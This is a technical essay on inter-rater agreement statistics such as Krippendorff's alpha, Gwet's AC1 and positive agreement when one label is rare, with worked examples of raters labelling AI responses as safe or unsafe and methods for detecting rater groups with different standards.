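For yes/no labels, E₁ equals the expected disagreement in alpha's formula. So when one label becomes more common, alpha's E rises and AC1's falls. The two are equal only at a base rate of 50%, where Gwet's estimate implies that raters guess on every item, even if they agree on all of them. The objection about guessing therefore applies to AC1 too.

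AC1 also has no fixed value for raters who pay no attention to the items. Suppose two people each say yes to a random 5% of items without reading any. They will agree about 90.5% of the time, and their AC1 will be (0.905 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or 0.90, while their alpha will be about zero. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, warn against applying the usual verbal labels for kappa to AC1. On the most common scale, anything above 0.81 is "almost perfect", which would include the 0.90 from these two raters.

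### The exchange of 2016

The two sides argued directly in the journal *Methodology*. In *Mistakes and How to Avoid Mistakes in Using Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Feng surveyed studies from two leading communication journals and found that researchers had misused several reliability measures for 30 years. He also criticised alpha and defended AC1. Krippendorff (2016) objected in *Misunderstanding Reliability*, and Feng and Zhao (2016) replied in *Do Not Force Agreement*.

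Krippendorff's first disagreement with Feng and Zhao was about what reliability is. He called it "the ability to rely on data", while they took it to mean whether raters can give consistent results. They accused him of changing his definition, since he had earlier described alpha as a measure of agreement among observers. Both definitions are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about table C, where the raters gave the same label to 90 of 100 items but nobody could rely on their yes labels.

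Krippendorff also argued that AC1 isn't a chance-corrected agreement score unless expected agreement and expected disagreement are equal. Feng and Zhao answered with Gwet's derivation, which explains where E₁ comes from, but people labelling blindly can still get an AC1 of 0.90.

Feng and Zhao's best point was that a good estimate of chance agreement should rise with difficulty, because people guess more on harder tasks. They reported that alpha's estimate falls instead. A likely reason is that struggling raters spread their labels more evenly across the categories, which lowers the estimate. They also said that AC1's estimate rises strongly with difficulty, but Zhao's later experiment did not support this.

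The last dispute concerned variation in the data. In 2011, Krippendorff proposed a check for whether the data contain enough information to judge reliability. Feng and Zhao replied that high agreement and low alpha still occur together in data that pass the check. They are right, but this doesn't show that alpha is wrong. Table C has only ten yes ratings, so its low alpha could partly be due to chance. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, there would be 1,000 yes ratings and no matches among them. Alpha would still be about −0.05, but it would be strong evidence that the raters don't share a standard for "yes".

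### An experiment with known answers

Zhao, Feng and two colleagues tested seven agreement measures on a task with known answers. More than 300 people in 53 cities looked at bars on a screen and judged which was longest. The longest bar exceeded the next longest by one to eight pixels. The researchers assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of ratings. The sessions varied in difficulty, number of categories (two to eight) and how unevenly the correct answers were distributed (50:50, 75:25 or 99:1).

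Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could estimate how often raters agreed by chance. Someone guessing between the two longest bars is as likely to be right as wrong, so pairs who both guessed should agree on the right bar as often as on the wrong one. The researchers therefore doubled the share of wrong agreements to get true chance agreement, and subtracted this from raw agreement to get what they called true reliability.

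The table shows their averages for four of the measures. Bennett's S assumes that guesses fall evenly across the categories. With two categories it equals 2A − 1, which is also the formula for PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa.

| | Average over all sessions | At 50:50 | At 99:1 | Variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | – |
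| Raw agreement | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 72% |
| Bennett's S | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 69% |
| Alpha | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 31% |

Alpha, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi performed worst, with almost identical results. From the easiest task to the hardest, true chance agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.38, while alpha's estimate of it fell from 0.63 to 0.51. AC1's estimate rose only from 0.15 to 0.19 and was almost uncorrelated with difficulty.

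These results are good evidence that alpha poorly estimates how often two people agree for good reasons, averaged over all items. They are much weaker evidence about rare categories. "True reliability" starts from raw agreement, which gives raw agreement an advantage, and it can be high even when most labels for a rare category are wrong. In Gwet's earlier example, the raters are right 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of items, and both are wrong on 1%, so their true reliability by this definition is 0.80 at any base rate. If only 1% of items are true cases, about eleven in twelve of their yes labels are wrong. Cohen's kappa is then 0.07, which gives some warning of these errors.

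Zhao and colleagues, who were already critics of alpha, list other limits. Comparing bars doesn't represent all rating tasks, and each session had only two raters. The participants also didn't know how common each answer was, whereas people screening for a rare harm often do. Even so, according to the 2024 paper on reliability hierarchies, some researchers have since cited the experiment as a reason to report only raw agreement. That paper recommends choosing at least two measures to suit the situation.

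### Positive and negative agreement

Positive agreement is the chance that, when one rater chose the rare category, another rater chose it too. For two raters and a rare "yes",

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + only first yes + only second yes)

Negative agreement is the same calculation for "no" labels. Positive agreement is the same as the F1 score used in machine learning, with one rater's labels treated as the predictions and the other's as the correct answers.

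One way to calculate positive agreement with more than two raters is to find, for each yes rating, the share of that item's other raters who also said yes, then average those shares. If three raters label an item and two say yes, each of those two ratings scores a half. Vanbelle and colleagues also describe calculating positive agreement for each pair of raters and averaging the results. In their example of five obstetricians reading 20 fetal heart traces, the first method gives 0.66 and the second 0.69, because one obstetrician called far more traces abnormal than the others did. Vanbelle and colleagues generally prefer the first method.

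Here are all the scores for the three tables from the previous section, each with 100 items and ten disagreements.

| | Table A (50% yes) | Table B (10% yes) | Table C (5% yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Positive agreement | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Negative agreement | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

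PABAK is the same in all three tables because it is raw agreement on a different scale. It equals the kappa the raters would have had if yes and no had been equally common and they had disagreed just as often. The raters in table C never agree on a yes, but only alpha and positive agreement reflect this problem, and AC1 even rises slightly from table B to table C.

Raw agreement can't show this because it is the weighted average p × positive agreement + (1 − p) × negative agreement. In table C, positive agreement has a weight of only 5%.

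Alpha follows positive agreement for a simple reason. If d is the share of rater pairs that disagree, positive agreement is 1 − d/(2p). Putting this into the base-rate formula for alpha gives

alpha ≈ (positive agreement − p) / (1 − p)

Alpha is positive agreement corrected for chance, since raters who said yes at random would match a share p of each other's yes ratings. When p is small, the correction is small and alpha is close to positive agreement. AC1 equals 1 − d/(1 − 2p(1 − p)), which approaches raw agreement, 1 − d, as p shrinks. For a yes/no label, AC1 always lies between PABAK and raw agreement.

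The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two tasks. In the political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues labelled, raw agreement was 90% on Thrall's commercial issues and 88% on Clark and Dolan's fiscal policy. Thrall's task has the higher AC1 (0.88 against 0.78, calculated from the published figures) but the lower agreement on the rarer label (0.43 against 0.83). A researcher who needs to find the texts with the rarer label therefore has more reason to trust the fiscal policy labels.

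### How recent AI studies use AC1

Several recent papers treat a low kappa as an artefact and rely on AC1 instead. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of language models as judges, reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 but omits Cohen's kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. For a yes/no label, these three statistics measure nearly the same thing, and none of them shows whether the raters agree on the rare label.

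*Move Fast and Mend Things* takes high AC1 values as evidence of strong reliability, even in the subsets where one rater never used the rare category. Kappa is uninformative in those subsets, but it is also true that the two raters never agreed on a rare-category item there. They may be right about almost every item, but these subsets provide no evidence that they would agree on a rare one.

*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as assistants in transit kiosks, gives a similar explanation. Two people and a language model scored 100 case-rubric pairs from 0 to 2. The second person gave the top score 89 times, the first 78 times and the model 73 times. The paper calls the second person's near-zero weighted kappa a "prevalence artefact" and cites values between 0.81 and 0.89 for AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses.

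Skew alone doesn't explain a kappa near zero. This kappa weights disagreements by the square of their size, and it is zero when two sets of scores are uncorrelated. Suppose we count only whether each pair received the top score. If the second person's 11 lower scores had all fallen among the 22 pairs that the first person marked down, Cohen's kappa would have been 0.61. If they had all fallen among the 27 that the model marked down, it would have been 0.50. The near-zero result suggests that the second person mostly marked down different pairs. This is weak evidence because there are only 11 of them, but it is a reason to read those pairs before trusting the scores.

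### A worked example with 11.8% "yes"

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports enough to calculate everything. Its raters graded search results by answering four increasingly strict questions, and a "yes" to the strictest, "Complete", gave a result the top grade of 4. Raters answered "yes" to that question 11.8% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846.

The base-rate formula has already given raw agreement of about 88% for these answers. More exactly, observed disagreement is 0.123 and expected disagreement is 0.208. The other scores follow:

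- Positive agreement is 1 − 0.123/(2 × 0.118), or about 0.48.
- Negative agreement is 1 − 0.123/(2 × 0.882), or about 0.93.
- AC1 should be 1 − 0.123/(1 − 0.208), or about 0.845, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

When one rater called a document complete, another rater agreed slightly less than half the time. That is well above the 12% expected from random labelling, but one rater's yes is still weak evidence that a document deserves the top grade. AC1 makes agreement look better partly because raters answering at random with the same share of yes answers would already score 0.74. The paper bases its conclusions on the average grade from at least three raters per document, and estimates the reliability of those averages at 0.80.

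If a paper gives kappa and AC1 but not the base rate, you can calculate the base rate from the two scores. The disagreement expected by chance is (1 − AC1) divided by the sum of (1 − AC1) and (1 − kappa). With an AC1 of 0.846 and a kappa of 0.411, this is 0.154/0.743, or 0.207. It equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, so p is about 11.7%. The method works for yes/no labels with Fleiss' kappa or alpha, and only roughly with Cohen's kappa. It doesn't show which of the two labels is the rare one.

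### Choosing what to calculate

Which number to calculate depends on what someone needs to know about the labels. The last column shows what each number would be if two people independently said yes to a random 5% of items.

| Number | Question it answers | Blind labelling, 5% yes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do two raters give an item the same label? | 0.905 |
| PABAK | The same, on a scale where tossing a fair coin scores 0 | 0.81 |
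| AC1 | Nearly the same as raw agreement when one label is rare | 0.90 |
| Alpha | How much better than shuffled labels do the raters tell these items apart? | 0 |
| Positive agreement | If one rater says yes, how often does another? | 0.05 |
| Negative agreement | If one rater says no, how often does another? | 0.95 |

If mistakes on either label are equally serious, raw agreement describes well how much the answer key would change with a different rater, and PABAK and AC1 add little to it. Alpha better indicates whether the labels separate the items at all.

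If a benchmark is meant to test detection of the rare category, positive agreement matters most. Suppose two raters each mark 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies as harmful, but have only 25 of those replies in common. Positive agreement is then 0.50, although raw agreement is 95% and AC1 is about 0.94. A system that copied the first rater's labels exactly would detect 100% of the harmful replies when scored against that rater's labels, but only 50% when scored against the second rater's.

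Positive agreement should be reported with the base rate, because 0.50 is well above chance when 5% of labels are "yes" but no better than chance when half of them are. The same raters will have lower positive agreement where true cases are rarer, so the figure should come from items with about the same proportion of true cases as the benchmark. Where most labels are "yes" and the benchmark is meant to detect the occasional "no", negative agreement should be used instead.

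## How groups of raters with different standards change the scores

Raters who apply different standards to a rare label can produce the same low alpha as raters who make scattered mistakes, provided the strict and lenient raters label the same items. If each group labels separate items, the ratings don't show the disagreement between the groups, and alpha can be too high.

### Five raters with two standards

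Suppose five raters judge whether each of 100 model responses is safe or unsafe. The three lenient raters mark the same four responses as unsafe. The two strict raters mark those four and the same 20 others. The raters within each group agree on every response.

Five raters form ten pairs. Three pairs consist of two lenient raters, one consists of the two strict raters, and the other six consist of one lenient and one strict rater. Each of those six pairs disagrees on 20 responses, which makes 120 disagreements. The ten pairs make 1,000 comparisons across 100 responses, so observed disagreement is 12% and raw agreement is 88%.

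The lenient raters give 12 unsafe ratings between them and the strict raters give 48. That is 60 out of 500, a base rate of 12%. Expected disagreement and alpha are then

2 × 60 × 440 / (500 × 499) = 0.212

alpha = 1 − 0.120/0.212 = 0.43

### The same alpha without any groups

Each of the 20 disputed responses has two unsafe votes, both from the strict raters. If these votes were instead spread evenly, each of the ten possible pairs of raters would supply both unsafe votes on two of the responses. Every rater belongs to four pairs, so each would mark eight disputed responses as unsafe, plus the four that everyone marks, for a total of 12. Any two raters would disagree on the 12 responses where exactly one of them voted "unsafe", so every pair would agree on 88% of responses.

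| | Two groups | No groups |
|---|---|---|
| Responses each rater marks unsafe | 4, 4, 4, 24, 24 | 12 each |
| Agreement of individual pairs | 100% in four, 80% in six | 88% in all ten |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Alpha | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| AC1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Alpha is the same because its formula uses only the number of times each label occurs on each item, not which raters chose it. *RedactionBench* gives the formula for yes/no labels. An item with m ratings, of which n₀ are "safe" and n₁ are "unsafe", adds 2 × n₀ × n₁ / (m − 1) to the total disagreement. Each disputed response has three safe ratings and two unsafe ones, so it adds 2 × 3 × 2 / 4 = 3. Twenty of them add 60, and dividing by the 500 ratings again gives an observed disagreement of 0.12.

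Alpha is designed to ignore which rater gave which label. Hayes and Krippendorff require a good measure to give the same result when raters swap places. Alpha goes further, because its value stays the same even when raters swap labels on only some items. One of Krippendorff's methods for calculating it starts by replacing the raters' individual labels with a count of each label on each item. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, points out the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable, which he calls an ideal that might be workable only for very simple tasks.

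Raw agreement, AC1 and Fleiss' kappa use the same counts, as does positive agreement when averaged over ratings, so the split doesn't change any of them. The average of Cohen's kappa over pairs is higher when there are two groups. The four pairs that agree perfectly score 1, which raises the average to 0.54 even though the other six score 0.23. A reader who compared only these averages would think the raters with conflicting standards were more reliable.

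Exactly two unsafe votes on every disputed response can still be a sign that groups of raters have different standards. Independent mistakes would rarely produce this pattern, because some responses would get one unsafe vote and others three.

An alpha of 0.43 also occurs in real data. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) report this value for 950 German TikTok comments, each labelled by three crowdworkers for hostility towards immigrants. An expert then relabelled 120 of the comments used for evaluation. The expert's kappa with individual crowdworkers averaged 0.65, while the crowdworkers' kappa with each other averaged 0.47. Hakimi and colleagues take this to justify combining the crowdworkers' votes into a majority label.

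A rater can agree with the others more than they agree with each other even when the raters fall into groups. In the five-rater example, a sixth rater who shared the lenient standard would have an average kappa of 0.69 with the other five, compared with 0.54 among those five. The same pattern appears in the version without groups if the sixth rater marks only the four undisputed responses. That rater's average kappa with the others would be 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the others.

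### How different base rates limit agreement

Two raters who use a label at different rates have to disagree on some items. Let x be the share of items that only the strict rater marks, and y the share that only the lenient rater marks. Their disagreement is x + y. The difference between their base rates is x − y, because the items that both of them mark cancel out. So, if both raters labelled the same items,

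disagreement ≥ difference in base rates

In the example, the strict raters mark 24% of the responses and the lenient raters mark 4%. The strict raters mark everything that the lenient raters mark, so a strict and a lenient rater disagree on exactly 20% of the responses, the minimum possible at these rates.

Because of this minimum, alpha for two raters whose average base rate is p can be at most about 1 − (difference in base rates) / (2p(1 − p)).

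| Lenient rater's base rate | Strict rater's base rate | Minimum disagreement | Maximum alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 2% | 0.79 |
| 4% | 8% | 4% | 0.65 |
| 4% | 24% | 20% | 0.17 |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 0.60 |

When a label is rare, the ratio between two raters' base rates affects alpha more than the difference between them. If one rater uses the rarer label twice as often as the other, alpha must be below 0.667, however carefully they both work. If one uses it one and a half times as often, alpha must be below 0.800. At a base rate of about 5%, a difference of two percentage points in how often two raters say "unsafe" is enough to keep alpha below the usual threshold of 0.800.

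In a larger panel, only some pairs of raters include one from each group, so the difference in base rates is multiplied by the share of pairs that do. For the five raters that share is 0.6, so alpha can be at most 1 − 0.6 × 0.20/0.211, or 0.43. The raters in the example are already at this maximum, so reading the responses more carefully wouldn't raise their alpha unless at least one group changed how often it used the label.

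The maximum also depends on how many raters come from each group. In the next table, the two standards stay fixed and only the number of strict raters changes.

| Strict raters out of five | Base rate | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 16% | 88% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 20% | 92% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 24% | 100% | 1 |

Replacing one lenient rater with a strict one makes unsafe ratings more common, which raises alpha from 0.43 to 0.55 without changing raw agreement. A single dissenter lowers alpha to 0.46 if strict, but only to 0.75 if lenient. A project that recruited all its raters from one group would report perfect agreement, although the two groups would produce very different answer keys.

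Two groups can have the same base rate but different standards. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) simulate two comments that divide raters by gender, with each group calling a different comment toxic. Combining the ratings of both comments hides the role of gender, because each group has called one of the two toxic. Likewise, if the lenient and strict raters had all marked the four undisputed responses, and each group had also marked ten that the other did not, both groups would have a base rate of 14%. The minimum disagreement would be zero, but each mixed pair would still disagree on 20 responses.

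### Why Cohen's kappa is higher than alpha

For one lenient and one strict rater, Cohen's kappa is 0.23 and alpha is 0.17. Raw agreement is 80% for both scores, so the gap comes from expected agreement. Kappa uses each rater's own base rate:

0.04 × 0.24 + 0.96 × 0.76 = 0.739

Alpha pools the two raters' labels, which gives 28 unsafe ratings out of 200 and an expected agreement of 0.758. The scores are then

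kappa = (0.800 − 0.739)/(1 − 0.739) = 0.23

alpha = (0.800 − 0.758)/(1 − 0.758) = 0.17

Kappa's baseline uses each rater's own rate of "unsafe" labels. Because one rater says "unsafe" six times as often as the other, kappa counts some of the resulting disagreement as expected by chance. If each rater had marked 14 responses unsafe, with four in common, they would still disagree on 20 and alpha would still be 0.17, but kappa would fall from 0.23 to 0.17. This is the second paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described.

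Hayes and Krippendorff object that a systematic difference between raters can raise kappa. They also object that kappa is zero when two raters' labels are unrelated to each other, rather than when the labels are unrelated to the items, as with alpha.

Artstein and Poesio defend kappa with the example of an optimist and a pessimist who give advice on shares. The two agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, so their advice is less reproducible, but a client has more reason to believe it when both say "buy". Similarly, there is more reason to trust the four responses that both the lenient and the strict rater mark. If the two had labelled at random at their own rates, they would have marked about one response in common, compared with about two if each had labelled at random at the pooled rate of 14%.

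Artstein and Poesio say that the choice between kappa and a pooled score such as alpha should depend on what the score is for, and they recommend a pooled score for judging whether an annotation procedure is reproducible. Some researchers instead recommend kappa whenever raters' label distributions differ, because they believe that pooled scores require similar distributions, which Artstein and Poesio call a misconception. In many projects, several people label a small sample and then one person labels each remaining item. Whether the answer key listed one of the 20 disputed responses as unsafe would then depend on who labeled it. The difference between strict and lenient raters makes such a benchmark less reliable, and alpha correctly counts that difference in full.

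The choice between alpha and kappa matters less with more raters. One version of Cohen's kappa for larger panels averages expected agreement over all pairs of raters before calculating a single score. It gives 0.44 for the five raters, barely above alpha's 0.43. In a study with 18 raters, Artstein and Poesio found that alpha and a variant using each rater's own distribution never differed beyond the third decimal place. This doesn't apply to an average of separate pairwise kappas, which is 0.54 for the five raters.

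A large gap between an average kappa and alpha can also have causes other than different standards. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful election-related posts, reports 91.3% agreement on its hate speech label, with an average kappa of 0.32 and an alpha of 0.18. Most of this gap probably comes from averaging over many small groups of raters, or from the two scores covering different ratings. Raters further to the political right were slightly more likely to use the label, but this difference probably explains little of the gap. Two raters who disagree on 8.7% of posts can differ by at most 8.7 percentage points in how often they use the label. For a pair with 91.3% agreement and an alpha of 0.18, a difference that large could raise kappa only to about 0.21.

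Neither score shows whether raters see the items differently or only use different thresholds. *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999), describes how two doctors reading the same X-rays may notice the same abnormalities but require different amounts before calling an X-ray abnormal. Similarly, the lenient and strict raters may rank the responses identically from least to most harmful, with the strict raters starting to say "unsafe" at a lower level of harm.

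The tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly two raters' underlying scores correlate, even if the raters use different thresholds. It assumes that each yes/no label comes from a score on a normally distributed scale. In the example, the correlation between a lenient and a strict rater is 1 because the lenient rater never marks a response that the strict rater passes. It would be well below 1 if each had marked ten responses that the other passed. A high tetrachoric correlation with a low alpha suggests that the raters need a common threshold, although the estimate depends on the assumed scale, which nobody can observe.

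### When each group labels different items

So far, every rater has labelled every response. Many projects instead divide the responses into batches, and a batch may go entirely to one group of raters.

Suppose one group of raters labels half the responses, and each rater marks a random 10% of them "unsafe". Another group labels the other half, and each rater marks a random 50% "unsafe". The labels don't depend on what the responses say, so alpha within each group is about zero.

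| | First half | Second half | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Observed disagreement | 18% | 50% | 34% |
| Expected disagreement | 18% | 50% | 42% |
| Alpha | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

Observed disagreement for all the responses is 0.34, the average of the two halves. Expected disagreement is higher, at 0.42, because it also includes pairs of labels from different halves, which differ more often. Observed disagreement includes no such pairs because no response has labels from both groups. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.34/0.42, or 0.19, even though none of the labels depends on the content of the response.

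The inflation grows quickly with the difference in base rates. If two equal halves are labelled at random, alpha is the squared difference between their base rates divided by 4p(1 − p), where p is the overall base rate. Base rates of 10% and 90% would give an alpha of 0.64.

A difference in standards between two groups can show up as disagreement only on responses that both groups label. Suppose the project in the first example divides its 100 responses at random, giving 50 to the three lenient raters and 50 to the two strict ones. The raters within each group still agree perfectly, so raw agreement is 100% and alpha is 1. But the answer key would have about two unsafe responses in the lenient raters' half and about 12 in the strict raters' half. When all five raters labelled everything, alpha was 0.43, even though their standards were the same.

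A difference in base rates can also come from the items. If the second half contained more unsafe responses, the raters would have detected a difference between the two halves, although not between responses within each half. Artstein compares this to two people guessing the weights of elephants and mice. They may agree almost perfectly overall because they both know that elephants weigh more, even if they can't tell a heavy elephant from a light one or a heavy mouse from a light one.

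Artstein also gives a real example, in which four raters scored a virtual character's replies for coherence from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.79 overall and 0.79 for direct answers, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The raters gave most evasive replies low scores and most direct answers high ones, and this contrast kept the overall alpha high. *RedactionBench*'s low alphas within its two kinds of passage show the same effect. The overall alpha matters if a benchmark needs to separate the two kinds of item, while the alpha within each kind matters if it needs to separate items of the same kind.

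For the same reason, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) notes that its overall alpha, which measures agreement between human experts and a language model on 14 items, is not an average of the alphas for its three item categories.

In 1993, the statistician Irene Guggenmoos-Holzmann compared such effects to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each of several groups changes or reverses when the groups are combined. In the batch example, neither group agrees more often than expected by chance, but the raters appear to when the data are combined.

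Guggenmoos-Holzmann's later paper, *The Meaning of Kappa* (1996), applies the idea to a rater who judges the same items more than once. It assumes that the rater is consistent on clear items and guesses on the rest. Cohen's kappa then equals the share of clear items only if the rater says "yes" as often when guessing as when labeling clear items. If the sample mixes patients with and without a disease, and the rater guesses "yes" more often for those who have it, kappa can overstate the share of clear items. In one of her examples, a pathologist examined 70 prostate biopsies three times. Kappa was 0.79, but a model that estimated the guessing rate separately gave a share of clear items of 0.65, with a standard error of 0.20. The example is therefore only weak evidence of the size of kappa's overstatement.

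### When one group scores lower on a scale

Groups often differ in how severely they score items as well as in which items they flag. Artstein describes a study in which people read phrases from medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", and judged how likely the condition was. People with medical training judged it more likely than people without. Artstein considers the trained readers' interpretation closer to what the writers meant, because doctors had written the records for other doctors. A consistent difference between groups can therefore mean that one group is better informed.

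The effect on alpha depends on the distance function and on how widely the items vary. Suppose the same five raters score each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and the lenient raters always score one point lower than the strict raters. Raw agreement is 40%, because only four of the ten pairs of raters are in the same group and give the same score. The table shows alpha for two sets of 100 responses. Interval alpha measures each disagreement by the squared difference between the two scores.

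| Lenient raters' scores | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 responses each at 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 90 responses at 1 and ten at 3 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

In the first set, ordinal alpha passes the usual threshold of 0.800 even though a lenient and a strict rater never give a response the same score. Their scores differ by only one point, which is small compared with the differences between responses. For interval alpha, observed disagreement is 0.60 because six in ten pairs of scores for the same response differ by one point. Two scores drawn at random from the whole set have an average squared difference of 2.99, so alpha is 1 − 0.60/2.99, or 0.80.

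In the second set, most responses are alike, and the average squared difference between two randomly chosen scores falls to 1.20. The groups differ by as much as before, but interval alpha drops to 0.50. A rare category causes the same problem for yes/no labels.

Ordinal alpha drops much further, to 0.18, because its distances depend on how many ratings lie between two scores. The lenient raters give most responses a 1, and the strict raters give the same responses a 2. Those two scores account for 450 of the 500 ratings, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as long. The step from 3 to 4 counts as very short because so few ratings have those scores. If the steps between scores are equal, interval alpha is a better measure of a constant difference between groups.

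A correlation would not show the difference. In both sets, any two raters' scores have a correlation of 1, because all the raters put the responses in the same order with the same spacing. Cronbach's alpha, which is easy to confuse with Krippendorff's, would also be 1. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cronbach's alpha as a measure of agreement because it measures whether raters are consistent with each other and ignores whether they give the same scores.

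The difference can disappear or become much worse when researchers convert the scale to yes/no labels, depending on how many responses have scores on both sides of the cut-off. In the second set, if a score of 3 or more counts as unsafe, all five raters mark the same ten responses as unsafe, and alpha is 1. If the cut-off is 2 instead, the lenient raters still mark only those ten, but the strict raters mark all 100, and alpha falls to −0.08.

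Agreement between groups on a scale can be low because one group scores consistently lower or because the groups rank the items differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) finds low agreement across broad demographic groups of crowd raters who scored the safety of AI output, which could have either cause. If the groups scored the same items, subtracting each group's average score before calculating interval alpha distinguishes the two causes. This would raise interval alpha to 1 in both sets above, but alpha would stay low if the groups had ranked the responses differently.

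## How to find rater groups in the data

Alpha and raw agreement don't depend on who gave which label, so neither can show whether raters fall into groups. Finding groups requires the individual labels, an identifier for each rater, and a reasonable number of items that several raters labelled.

The table lists seven checks in order, with results for two versions of the previous section's example of five raters and 100 responses. In the first version, three raters are lenient and two are strict. The second has the same number of disagreements, but spread evenly. Alpha is 0.43 in both.

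| Check | Two groups | No groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of "unsafe" labels, by rater | 4%, 4%, 4%, 24%, 24% | 12% each |
| 2. Raw agreement of each pair | 100% or 80% | 88% |
| 3. Alpha with one rater left out | 0.45 or 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4. Clusters | Three lenient, two strict | None |
| 5. Average agreement within and between groups | 100% and 80% | 88% and 88% |
| 6. Share of possible splits with at least as large a gap | 1 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
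| 7. Likely match with own labels two weeks later | Close to 100% | About 90% |

The last row assumes that the two groups have stable standards, and that the scattered votes in the other version are chance.

### Label distributions and the agreement matrix

A bar chart of each rater's labels takes a few minutes to make and reveals the crudest problems. In *Exposía*, two instructors graded each of 55 draft research proposals on 36 criteria, one of which was whether the required metadata was present. Every draft had the metadata, yet alpha on that criterion was −0.10. All of the disagreements, about 11, came from one instructor who had misunderstood the check, and a bar chart would have shown that this instructor's labels differed from everyone else's.

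The chart can mislead if raters labelled different items, because their shares may then differ only because the items do. It also does not show groups of raters who use a label equally often but on different items.

The agreement matrix catches the second kind of group. It has a row and a column for each rater, and each cell holds the raw agreement of that pair. This is the matrix for the two-group version:

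| | Lenient 1 | Lenient 2 | Lenient 3 | Strict 1 | Strict 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient 1** | – | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| **Lenient 2** | 100% | – | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| **Lenient 3** | 100% | 100% | – | 80% | 80% |
| **Strict 1** | 80% | 80% | 80% | – | 100% |
| **Strict 2** | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% | – |

In the version without groups, every cell is 88%, but in real data the cells would vary by chance. With 100 responses, the standard error of a pair's agreement is about three percentage points, so cells from 82% to 94% would be unremarkable. A block of cells at 100% beside a block at 80% falls outside that range.

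When one label is rare, most of the agreement in each cell is on the common label, which makes the blocks look more alike than they are. A second matrix showing positive agreement helps. In this example, positive agreement is 1.00 within the groups and 0.29 between them, compared with 0.50 for every pair in the version without groups.

### Leaving raters out

The next check is to recalculate alpha leaving out one rater at a time. If alpha is much higher without a particular rater, that rater disagrees with the rest.

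Artstein gives an example in which five raters judged whether computer-generated sentences expressed the intended meaning. Alpha for all five was 0.708. Removing rater E raised it to 0.740, while removing any one of the others left it between 0.680 and 0.715. The difference is clearer in the pairwise alphas, which range from 0.593 to 0.697 for the four pairs that include E and from 0.702 to 0.801 for the other six. Artstein calls E "somewhat of an outlier" but adds that E is not necessarily a worse rater than the others.

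This check can fail badly when two raters are unusual in the same way. In the five-rater example, removing one strict rater lowers alpha from 0.43 to 0.39, although raw agreement rises from 88% to 90%. Removing a lenient rater raises alpha to 0.45, while raw agreement falls to 87%. Alpha moves in the opposite direction from raw agreement in both cases because removing a rater also changes the mix of labels. Someone looking only at alpha might conclude that the lenient raters were the problem, but removing both strict raters raises alpha to 1.

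It is therefore also worth calculating alpha and raw agreement for every pair and trio of raters. Five raters form only 26 subsets of two or more, and Artstein lists all of them.

### Clusters, and agreement within and between them

Clustering programs use disagreement as the distance between raters and join the closest raters first. In the two-group version, the three lenient raters join at a distance of zero and so do the two strict raters, while the two clusters join only at 0.20. With so few raters, you can find the same groups by reordering the rows of the matrix by eye. In the version without groups, all the distances are 0.12, but a program set to find two clusters will still return two.

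Comparing agreement within groups to agreement between groups measures the size of a split. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone outside it. It measures internal agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and outside agreement with cross-replication reliability, which works like alpha but compares only raters from different groups. A ratio of about 1 means that group membership makes no difference. In the five-rater example, each group has an internal alpha of 1, and the cross-group figure is 0.23, the same as Cohen's kappa for one lenient and one strict rater, so the ratio is a little over 4.

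A ratio below 1 means that members agree with outsiders more than with each other, so the supposed group probably has no common standard.

The ratio of internal to cross-group agreement becomes unstable when agreement is low. In one dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analyse, raters over 50 from the region they call the Sinosphere have an internal alpha of 0.137 and a cross-group figure of 0.061. The ratio is 2.2, but the difference is only 0.08. The same difference between 0.80 and 0.72 would give a ratio of 1.1. Any report of a split should include both figures as well as the ratio.

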